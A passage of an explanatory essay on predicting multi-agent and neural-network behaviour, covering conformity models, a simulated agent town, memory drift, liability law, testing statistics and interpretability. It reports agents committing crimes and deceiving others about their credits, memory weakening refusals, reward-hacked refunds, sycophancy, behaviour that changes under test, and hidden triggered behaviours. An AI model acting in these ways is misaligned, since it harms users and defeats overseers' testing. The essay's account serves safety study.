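An agent that remembers up to five games, each a choice between two words, can have only 1,365 different memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) therefore asked each of four models what it would do given each possible memory, and used the stored answers to simulate groups far too large to run with the models themselves.

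Small groups were unpredictable, and their preferences could differ from those of their individual members. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly identical tendencies across the four models, yet groups of agents from two of the models settled on "her" and groups from the other two settled on "his".

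Chance mattered less in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and 100 per cent across four increasing group sizes. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words they chose between.

A simpler rule shows why size can have this effect. Suppose each agent independently prefers one word with a probability of 55 per cent, and the group adopts whichever word most agents chose first. A group of 25 adopts the preferred word 69 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,001 does so 99.9 per cent of the time. In the naming game, the preference also shifts as the agents' memories fill, so Flint and colleagues needed an equation that follows the memories. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, then

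d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term removes agents from memory *k* when they play again. The second adds agents that had memory *i*, met a partner with memory *j*, and ended up with memory *k*, which happens with probability *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*). The equation matches what large groups do and explains why large Llama groups never fully agreed on two word pairs.

A designer needs the complete table of responses to use it. Nobody could compile one for agents that exchange ordinary messages, because there would be too many possible memories to list.

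### Groups that remember what their members forget

A group can depend on its past even if no member remembers anything. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, they showed one agent the current opinions of all the others and asked for its own. Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

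*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is their own bias towards the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest and with any outside magnetic field. The group stops drifting when *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. For β = 2, solving this equation gives:

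| Bias *h* | Chance of choosing the first opinion in an evenly divided group | Share holding it once the group settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 99% or 3% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 99% |

With the weaker bias, the result depends on how many agents hold the first opinion at the start. If fewer than about 40 per cent do, the group will probably move to the opinion its members would otherwise reject, and stay there for a long time. With the stronger bias, only one result is stable.

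De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding agents that never changed their opinions and later removing them. On a question about gender self-identification and biological sex, 35 of these stubborn agents changed the opinion of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and the new opinion remained after those agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The formula predicted which questions would show a lasting change and roughly how many stubborn agents were needed to cause it.

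The researchers call a group "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly divided. This is not necessarily harmful. Agents also conform easily when each is shown all the others' opinions. Still, a company that tested only evenly divided groups would miss the second stable result, which it could have expected if it had measured β and *h*.

### Physics of Agents

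Real groups are less uniform, since their members differ and usually hear from only some of the others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied about 10,000 groups of this kind in *Physics of Agents*. Most had 32 agents, each with its own persona. The agents exchanged short messages for eight rounds, responding to either two-choice mathematics problems or political statements that they could accept or reject. Each agent's prompt labelled some of its contacts as friendly and others as unfriendly.

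The theory again comes from magnetism. Agent *i* has an opinion *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1 and a leaning *g*ᵢ, which the researchers estimated from the persona and the question. The connection *J*ᵢⱼ is 1 between friendly agents, −1 between unfriendly ones and 0 if they don't communicate. El and colleagues combine two kinds of pressure, social and personal, into a single quantity that they call the energy:

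*E* = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ − Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

The first term is the social pressure, which is low when friendly agents agree and unfriendly ones disagree. The second is the personal pressure, which is low when agents follow their own leanings. Agents tend to move towards lower energy, but with some randomness. A single strength for all connections predicted some models barely better than chance, so the researchers fitted separate strengths. In simplified form, their rule is

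*P*(*s*ᵢ = +1) = σ(*aF*ᵢ + *bU*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)

where *F*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ add up the opinions of the agent's friendly and unfriendly contacts, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability.

Across four models and both kinds of question, the friendly weight *a* was between 0.99 and 3.03, and the unfriendly weight *b* was between −0.47 and 0.73. In six of the eight combinations *b* was positive, so agents moved slightly towards the opinions of contacts they had been told were unfriendly. With so little repulsion, two camps can't stay apart for long, which helps to explain why groups usually ended in agreement. On the mathematics problems, friendly contacts with the correct answer had more influence than those with a wrong one, and more groups switched from a wrong answer to the correct one than the reverse. On the political statements, groups drifted to the right for three of the four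 models.

El and colleagues scored their forecasts so that always predicting "no change" for the next round would earn 50 per cent. Given the current opinions, the rule scored 75 to 86 per cent. It did about as well on mixed groups of 64 agents running on two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Given only the opening opinions, it scored 61 to 77 per cent over all eight rounds, only 4 to 13 points better than assuming that no agent would ever change its opinion.

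The rule was much better at forecasting how often each kind of result would occur, such as a group keeping its first majority or reversing it. On average, the predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. But when the researchers ran the same group four times, with identical personas, connections and question, the runs often ended differently. Groups are therefore more predictable than individuals in the way that a thousand coin tosses are more predictable than one. Such a forecast is useful to someone who runs a thousand groups, but it gives someone responsible for one group only the odds. Like the coarse descriptions of cellular automata, the rule also leaves out a lot, including everything in the messages except which side they support.

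### Ten agents in a simulated town

In 2026 several news outlets reported that AI agents left to run a virtual town had committed crimes. Fortune (2026) contrasted a stable democracy run by Claude with a Grok society that committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. The reports are based on a study by the company Emergence AI, described in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

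Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The towns differed only in the model behind the agents. Agents had jobs, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and had to earn energy to stay alive. They could talk, trade, vote on laws and use more than 120 software tools, including tools for punching, stealing and arson. The rules prohibited these crimes, but nothing enforced the rules. The crime numbers shown here come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post on the company's website.

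| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crime kept rising to the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | Violence and arson, then collapse within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Agents neglected to keep themselves alive |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 | Crime rose steeply, then levelled off |

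The Claude town looks better if judged by crime counts alone, because it also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the records showed it had some.

Emergence AI reported that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not among themselves, and suggested that safe agents can learn bad norms from others. The evidence for this is thin, since the two Claude agents there committed 3 crimes in 8,168 actions, according to Akkil and colleagues. Grok agents changed far more, and for the better, with crimes falling from 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. By the paper's lower count, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, and the third committed three. The model an agent ran on was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, though its role and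 history could both have contributed to the difference.

Some of the unplanned behaviour was constructive. On day 12, one Claude agent in the mixed town published a statistical analysis of the residents' aggression, citing four earlier papers by agents. The agent also took 47 actions to build a monument to agents that had died.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026), the researchers said the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The paper makes no such causal claim, and the explanation fits the Grok town poorly because that town lasted only four days.

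The figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had the same general character, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town in *Guardrails Between Agents* and found large variation between runs with identical rules. The models were cheaper versions, not each company's best. A business that deploys agents would normally give them a task, limit their tools and block some actions, and would be unlikely to supply a tool for arson. The study is good evidence that changing the model can transform how a group develops under the same written rules, but it can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents will misbehave.

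### Memory and updates after release

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. It withdrew Tay within a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Some of these messages were users' own words, which Tay repeated on request. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that the company had tested Tay under many conditions but had overlooked this kind of attack. Microsoft's earlier chatbot in China, XiaoIce, had talked with some 40 million people without a comparable failure.

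Most current chatbots don't change their parameters while people use them. Many keep a memory, which is usually text that a program saves and adds to later inputs. As a result, the unchanged network receives inputs that no tester wrote.

A simple model shows how far identical copies can drift apart in this way. Suppose an agent can handle a complaint by two equally effective methods, A and B, and its memory starts with one success for each. It picks a method with a probability equal to that method's share of the remembered successes, then records another success for that method. At release, every copy uses A half the time. After a thousand complaints, A's share of a copy's record is equally likely to be anything from almost none to almost all. In about one copy in five, a single method accounts for more than 90 per cent of the record. Testing the original would not reveal this, although anyone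 who knew the rule could calculate the odds.

The naming game gives a controlled measurement of the effect of memory in a real model. Two remembered games were enough to raise how often Llama 3.1 chose M from 51 to 85 per cent. The simulated towns allow no such comparison because every agent in them had a lasting memory.

Memory can also weaken safety training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested a coding agent before and after it built up a memory of its earlier work. With the memory, the agent refused little more than half of harmful requests, down from nearly all, though its parameters had not changed. They also describe reward hacking without any training, in which customer-service agents learn from remembered ratings to offer refunds nobody asked for.

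Companies also update parameters between versions, sometimes using data from users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began to withdraw it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and thought this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Unlike Tay, GPT-4o changed only when engineers chose to release an update, so they could return everyone to the earlier version. Undoing changes accumulated across thousands of separate memories is harder, because each copy has a different history.

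### Liability for what a product learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make manufacturers liable for some of these changes. Member states have to bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

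Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts judging this must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. They must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, which could include other companies' agents. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

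Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from something still under their control, such as a software update or the lack of one needed for safety. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

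The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It would therefore usually not cover the harm caused when a group of agents settles on a biased convention.

Unpredictability could still give a manufacturer a defence in member states that have not removed it. A company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under the company's control. The company's own ignorance is not enough. A manufacturer whose agent drifts as its memory grows will find this defence harder to argue now that researchers have published measurements of such drift.

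## Can behaviour be predicted by testing or examining the trained system?

A company's best chance to find a defect is before release, when the system's parameters are fixed and engineers can run a copy or examine its internals. They no longer have to derive its behaviour from the design, but they still have to predict how it will respond to requests nobody has tried. They can test a sample of requests and generalise from the results, or examine the network for evidence of how it will respond. Testing gives good estimates of how often a system fails on familiar kinds of request. Examination can reveal problems that tests miss, but researchers have used it far more often to explain behaviour than to predict it.

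### What a million clean tests establish

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of requests, and engineers test it on *n* requests drawn at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can reasonably rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result very unlikely, say less than 5 per cent. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

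| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

After a million tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 3,000 in a billion uses. The upper limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, which means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such sets of tests would be free of failures.

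Engineers can apply the rule without knowing how the system works, but only if use resembles the tests. Suppose a model always fails on one unusual kind of request, and one in ten million test requests is of that kind. A million tests will produce no failures about 90 per cent of the time. If users then discover that such requests get round the model's safeguards, and the share rises to one in a thousand, a billion uses will produce about a million failures. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct for that.

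### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A count of passes and failures doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Language models usually pick their words at random, according to the probabilities they calculate, so a model might refuse the same dangerous request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

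For each test request, they estimate the probability *p* that it draws out the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by generating many answers, or by calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful text. They then convert *p* to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that the highest scores should fall roughly on a straight line when the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a score is plotted against the score itself. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to requests rarer than any in the test.

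Under this pattern, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most effective of 1,000 works with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has halved, and halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 3 per cent (10^−1.5) for 10,000 requests and about 18 per cent (10^−0.75) for 100,000. A tester who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

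Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most effective one among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of models and sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. Some of the remaining forecasts were off by enormous factors, mostly where both the forecast and true probabilities were tiny. Forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

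Those figures are for the probability of one exact harmful text. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. They predicted whether some request would produce such an answer more than half the time, and were right in 75 per cent of cases. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking option in multiple-choice questions under thousands of different operating instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had raised the probability above one half.

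This improves on counting failures, but the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests, while popular models receive billions. Jones and colleagues also drew the later requests from the same source as the earlier ones, but people trying to misuse a model change their requests when the first ones fail.

### Right once, wrong the next time

A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when asked again. Suppose two models each answer 97 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and testers then ask every question five times and count only those a model gets right every time. If the first model always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions, it still scores 97 per cent, while if the second has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right on every try, it scores about 86 per cent (0.97⁵).

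Testers can't distinguish these two models by asking each question once. The difference matters because engineers could list the questions the first model gets wrong and warn its users, while the second might fail on any question at any time. Testers therefore have good reason to ask every question several times. They can also vary the wording, in case a correct answer depended on small details of the question.

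### What researchers find inside a network

Engineers can record every number a network computes, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how interpretability researchers extract features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and circuits, which are the connections through which features affect one another and the output. Early studies found individual units that kept track of quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had explicitly trained the networks to do this.

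Finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. A small classifier might read a sentence's length from one layer's activity even if no later layer uses that information. Researchers therefore alter the activity and check whether the output changes as their explanation implies. Most of this work, including the studies of grokking and induction heads, has explained behaviour that people had already seen. Barez and colleagues think it is still unclear whether current methods can catch the most serious failures that ordinary testing misses.

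### Does a neuron have one job?

Interpretability would be much easier if each of a network's units, often called neurons, had a function that people could describe. Researchers have generally thought that most do not. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

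The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, represent three concepts. Concept A produces the activities (1, 0), B produces (−0.5, 0.87) and C produces (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a concept, a later unit multiplies the two activities by that concept's pair of numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. When only A is present, the detector for A gives 1, while those for B and C both get −0.5 and give zero. When A and B are both present, their detectors each give only about 0.5, and the one for C still gives zero. Two neurons can thus represent three concepts well enough if the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron's activity is −0.5 for both B and C, so that neuron alone can't show which one is present.

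If networks work like this, researchers have to untangle the concepts, usually with sparse autoencoders, before they can study them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this untangling is mostly unnecessary. He helped to find the example that first persuaded many researchers of superposition, and now thinks they misread it. He retrained the old image network, keeping its size and training data but making ordinary improvements to its architecture. In the last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of the new network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but they still didn't combine unrelated things in one neuron.

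Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things acquired those responses in connected steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this account as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

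According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical ways to check AI systems, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections combine to produce an answer.

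Other measurements support part of Cammarata's case. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation in terms of its neurons can be as sparse as describing it with autoencoder features. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

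Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. The older view was therefore right that knowledge is spread across many neurons, but too pessimistic about whether people can interpret them.

### From neurons to behaviour

Cammarata's colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict the neurons' activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each one. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off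 and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing the strong activity could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

These predictions are about single neurons, but a model's answer depends on a great many of them at once. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity at each step raised the model's average error by only 2.9 per cent, so the model relies mostly on a small share of that activity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent limit in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the total number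 of neurons rose about twentyfold. Following a larger model's computation therefore means examining more neuron activity for each word, even if every neuron is easy to interpret.

The connections between a model's readable components also make its behaviour hard to predict. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied connections that are irrelevant or even harmful to a model's behaviour. A strong connection may seem to play a role even though the two components it links are never active together in ordinary text. A researcher who read only the weights would include that connection in an explanation of the model, although observing the model on ordinary text would give no reason to. Neither method would show for certain what happens if an unusual request activates both components.

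Comparing two models has been more useful for prediction than trying to interpret one completely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, including ones that appeared only in response to a trigger. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could fail a test of that knowledge while still containing it. However, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

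Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from trying to fully understand networks to monitoring models and tracing the causes of misbehaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only what such a model writes may therefore miss more of what leads to its decisions.

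### Estimating behaviour from the parameters

Knowing a system's structure can sometimes make it possible to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to test for. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if a model's answer meets three conditions. Suppose each condition holds for one answer in a million, and an examination of the network shows that they are independent. The probability that all three hold is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers could estimate the separate probabilities from about 3 million samples, but would need about 10¹⁸ to observe the combination. The reliability of the estimate depends on the evidence that the conditions are independent. If one cause tended to produce all three, the catastrophe could happen once in a million answers, a trillion times the estimated rate.

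Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs through it. The calculation for a single unit can be done by hand. Suppose a unit has weights of 3 and 4, and its two inputs independently follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the unit replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by sampling would need about 21,000 random inputs for a typical error of 1 per cent.

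In later layers, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and units that share inputs are correlated. Wu and colleagues therefore pass a summary from layer to layer with the averages, the correlations and, in more detailed versions, numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions had a squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the researchers proved that their approach outperforms sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough.

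The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,700 samples takes, it estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, with a typical error below 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event.

These networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a known formula. Training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't take into account, and nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. Wu and colleagues suggest that an estimator for trained networks may need a record of the training to separate this structure from what is still random. ARC had earlier tried related methods on trained language models, to estimate the chance that a particular word fragment would come next. According to *Low probability estimation*, methods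 that used the model's internal workings beat naive sampling there too, but the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

ARC conjectures that, for any architecture, a method that analyses a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling, if it has a suitable explanation of the network. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This could work even for failures that never occur during training, which ordinary training can't correct, but it would need a precise definition of a catastrophe.

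### Must a theory of a network be as complex as the network?

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that engineers have no theory that can help them predict what a large neural network will do. On this account, engineers trust a device because they have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with and is supported by tests. The only theory of a neural network is a list of its billions of weights, and the only way to use the list is to run the network. Passing a test is therefore no evidence about any other case. Worden compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, any untested entry could still be wrong.

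That conclusion is too strong if the tests are a random sample. If a tenth of the table's entries were wrong, the program would pass 120 random tests only about three times in a million. By the rule of three, passing all 120 rules out an error rate above about 2.5 per cent, however complicated the table is. Without a theory, engineers can't show that every entry is right, or that the program will work for someone who mostly needs the wrong entries, but they can learn a good deal about how often it fails.

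Some trained networks also have a theory much shorter than their list of weights. For example, the small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 used its rotation method even for sums that were not in its training data, which a table of the training examples couldn't have done. Nobody has a comparable theory of a large language model. Worden claims that one is impossible, but the list of weights doesn't prove this, because a system with a long description may also have a shorter one.

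A theory can also be useful without covering everything. General properties of networks like the two-unit example can be proved across a set of inputs, because their weights limit how quickly the output can change. After a successful training run, changing the example network's input by 0.01 changes its output by at most 0.01. Worden holds that no such proof is possible for any network, because an arbitrarily small change to the input might completely change the output, but the weights rule that out here. For a language model, however, replacing even one word of the input is a large change by this measure, and verifying large networks is hard.

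ARC accepts that a full explanation of a network might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but wants to give the explanation to an algorithm instead of a person. If that worked, people could predict the behaviour of a network that was too complex for them to understand. The random networks that Wu and colleagues studied are a small example, since nobody needs to understand their weights to calculate the average output.

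Worden's argument about guarantees is stronger. He warns that unsafe cases may be very close to ones that engineers have tested. No existing test or theory can rule out a rare, dangerous response from a large language model to a request unlike those it was tested on. Worden proposes enclosing the network in a simpler system that can block its outputs, so that engineers only have to prove things about the simpler system.

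## What can designers specify, if not the behaviour itself?

Under Worden's proposal to enclose a neural network in a simpler system, engineers no longer have to specify what the network will do, only which of its outputs may get through. Engineers of self-organising systems have long faced similar choices, because fixing every detail would remove the self-organisation they want.

### The trade-off between self-organisation and specification

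Buchli and Santini (2005), in *Complexity Engineering*, called this problem the self-organisation–specification trade-off. Suppose *N* variables describe a system at some chosen level of detail. Engineers constrain *N*c of them and leave the other *N*u to the system's own dynamics, so

*N*c + *N*u = *N*

As *N*c approaches *N*, outside forces determine everything and no self-organisation can happen. Buchli and Santini regard ordinary engineering as this limiting case. With very few constraints, however, a system can organise itself in many ways, and engineers struggle to specify what it should do.

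One of their examples is the logic gate, a basic component of computer chips with two input voltages and one output voltage. An engineer directly sets only the voltages, but strong electric fields, some of them built into the material, force the positions and speeds of the charged particles inside into a well-understood statistical pattern, so *N*c is close to *N*. Near the voltage at which the gate switches, the particles' own interactions start to matter and the output can flip back and forth, so engineers keep gates away from that region. A hydraulic piston is similar. The liquid has a vast number of molecules, but the cylinder lets the piston move along only one line, and the pressure sets its position.

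Buchli and Santini expect designers who accept looser control to get systems that withstand damage, adapt to change and sometimes do something useful that nobody planned. Any guarantees would be statistical, as they think all engineering guarantees are to some extent. *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design* (Ganesh, 2020) makes a similar case for building AI hardware from new components such as memristors, whose behaviour varies from one device to the next. The engineer would become a "facilitator" who guides self-organisation and controls only some aspects of the output.

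The trade-off is a way of thinking about design, not a theorem. For the logic gate, *N*c can be a few voltages or an enormous number of particle positions, depending on how one counts. Buchli and Santini give no measure of self-organisation to compare with it. They describe their ideas as "rather conceptual" and leave a demonstration on a simple model to future work.

Counting constraints also leaves out what they apply to, which matters because designers can constrain a system's result and leave its parts free. In the two-unit network described earlier, the designer fixed neither weight, but successful training brought the output for both examples to 1.

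### Specifying a picture and letting training find the rule

According to Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence*, formal methods offer no effective way to find a self-organising system that meets a given specification. Fromm concludes that engineers have to experiment on such systems as scientists experiment on nature. In some cases, gradient descent has since provided a way to find a system that meets the specification.

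Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, chose small pictures, such as a lizard emoji, and trained rules that make a single cell grow into them. Every cell on the grid has 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one says how alive it is, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning. Each step has four parts:

1. Each cell takes in its own 16 numbers and measures how steeply each one changes across its immediate neighbours, horizontally and vertically. This gives it 48 numbers.
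2. A neural network with about 8,000 parameters, identical in every cell, turns the 48 numbers into a change to the cell's 16.
3. A random half of the cells apply their changes, so the system doesn't depend on a central clock.
4. A cell resets to zero if neither it nor any of its eight neighbours is sufficiently alive.

Training runs this rule for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, then measures the squared difference between the result and the chosen picture. Gradient descent adjusts the rule, working backwards through all the steps.

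In Buchli and Santini's terms, the designers constrained four of each cell's 16 numbers, and only at the last step. Over a run of 80 steps, they constrained one value in 320. They did not specify how cells should signal to one another or which part of the lizard should grow first, but the cells still grew into the chosen picture. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that designers must give up control of a self-organising system's overall result.

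The target applied only up to step 96, so the designers had specified nothing about later behaviour. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran the rules for longer, some patterns died out, some kept growing and some happened to be almost stable.

To fix this, they trained the rule from a pool of 1,024 grids, each of which at first contained a single cell. At every training step they drew 32 grids, reset the one with the largest error to a single cell, ran the rule, and put the results back in the pool. Later runs therefore began where earlier ones had ended, often with a half-grown or misshapen lizard, and training favoured rules that corrected it. The picture became an attractor, a state to which a system returns from nearby states.

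Some of these patterns could also regrow missing pieces without being trained to. The lizard was quite good at it, but other patterns trained with the same settings responded differently. The researchers then erased a random circle from a few of the grids before each training step. Patterns trained this way recovered much better, even from rectangular cuts that had never appeared in training.

Mordvintsev and colleagues showed these results with animations of a few small patterns and did not report failure rates. They also had to see each failure before they knew what to add to the training. A chatbot designer can likewise train a model on the situations its own mistakes lead to. But the designer has no equivalent of the lizard picture, which gives the right value for every pixel, because nobody can supply the right reply to every conversation.

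When designers specify a looser target, training determines more of the behaviour. In *Neural Cellular Automata Model of Pattern Formation*, researchers trained similar cells to reproduce the general look of a texture, such as zebra stripes, without copying it exactly. They studied what the cells had learned and observed "a few surprising effects".

### Writing the local rules by hand

In Gershenson's method for designing self-organising systems, the designer writes rules for the parts and runs the system to see what the whole does. The method has five stages: representing the system as parts with goals, modelling their rules, simulating them, applying the result and evaluating it. The designer can return to an earlier stage at any time.

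Each part has a satisfaction σ between 0 and 1, and so does the system. The designer tries to reduce friction, which arises when one part's gain costs the others more than it is worth. For part *i* of a system with *n* parts,

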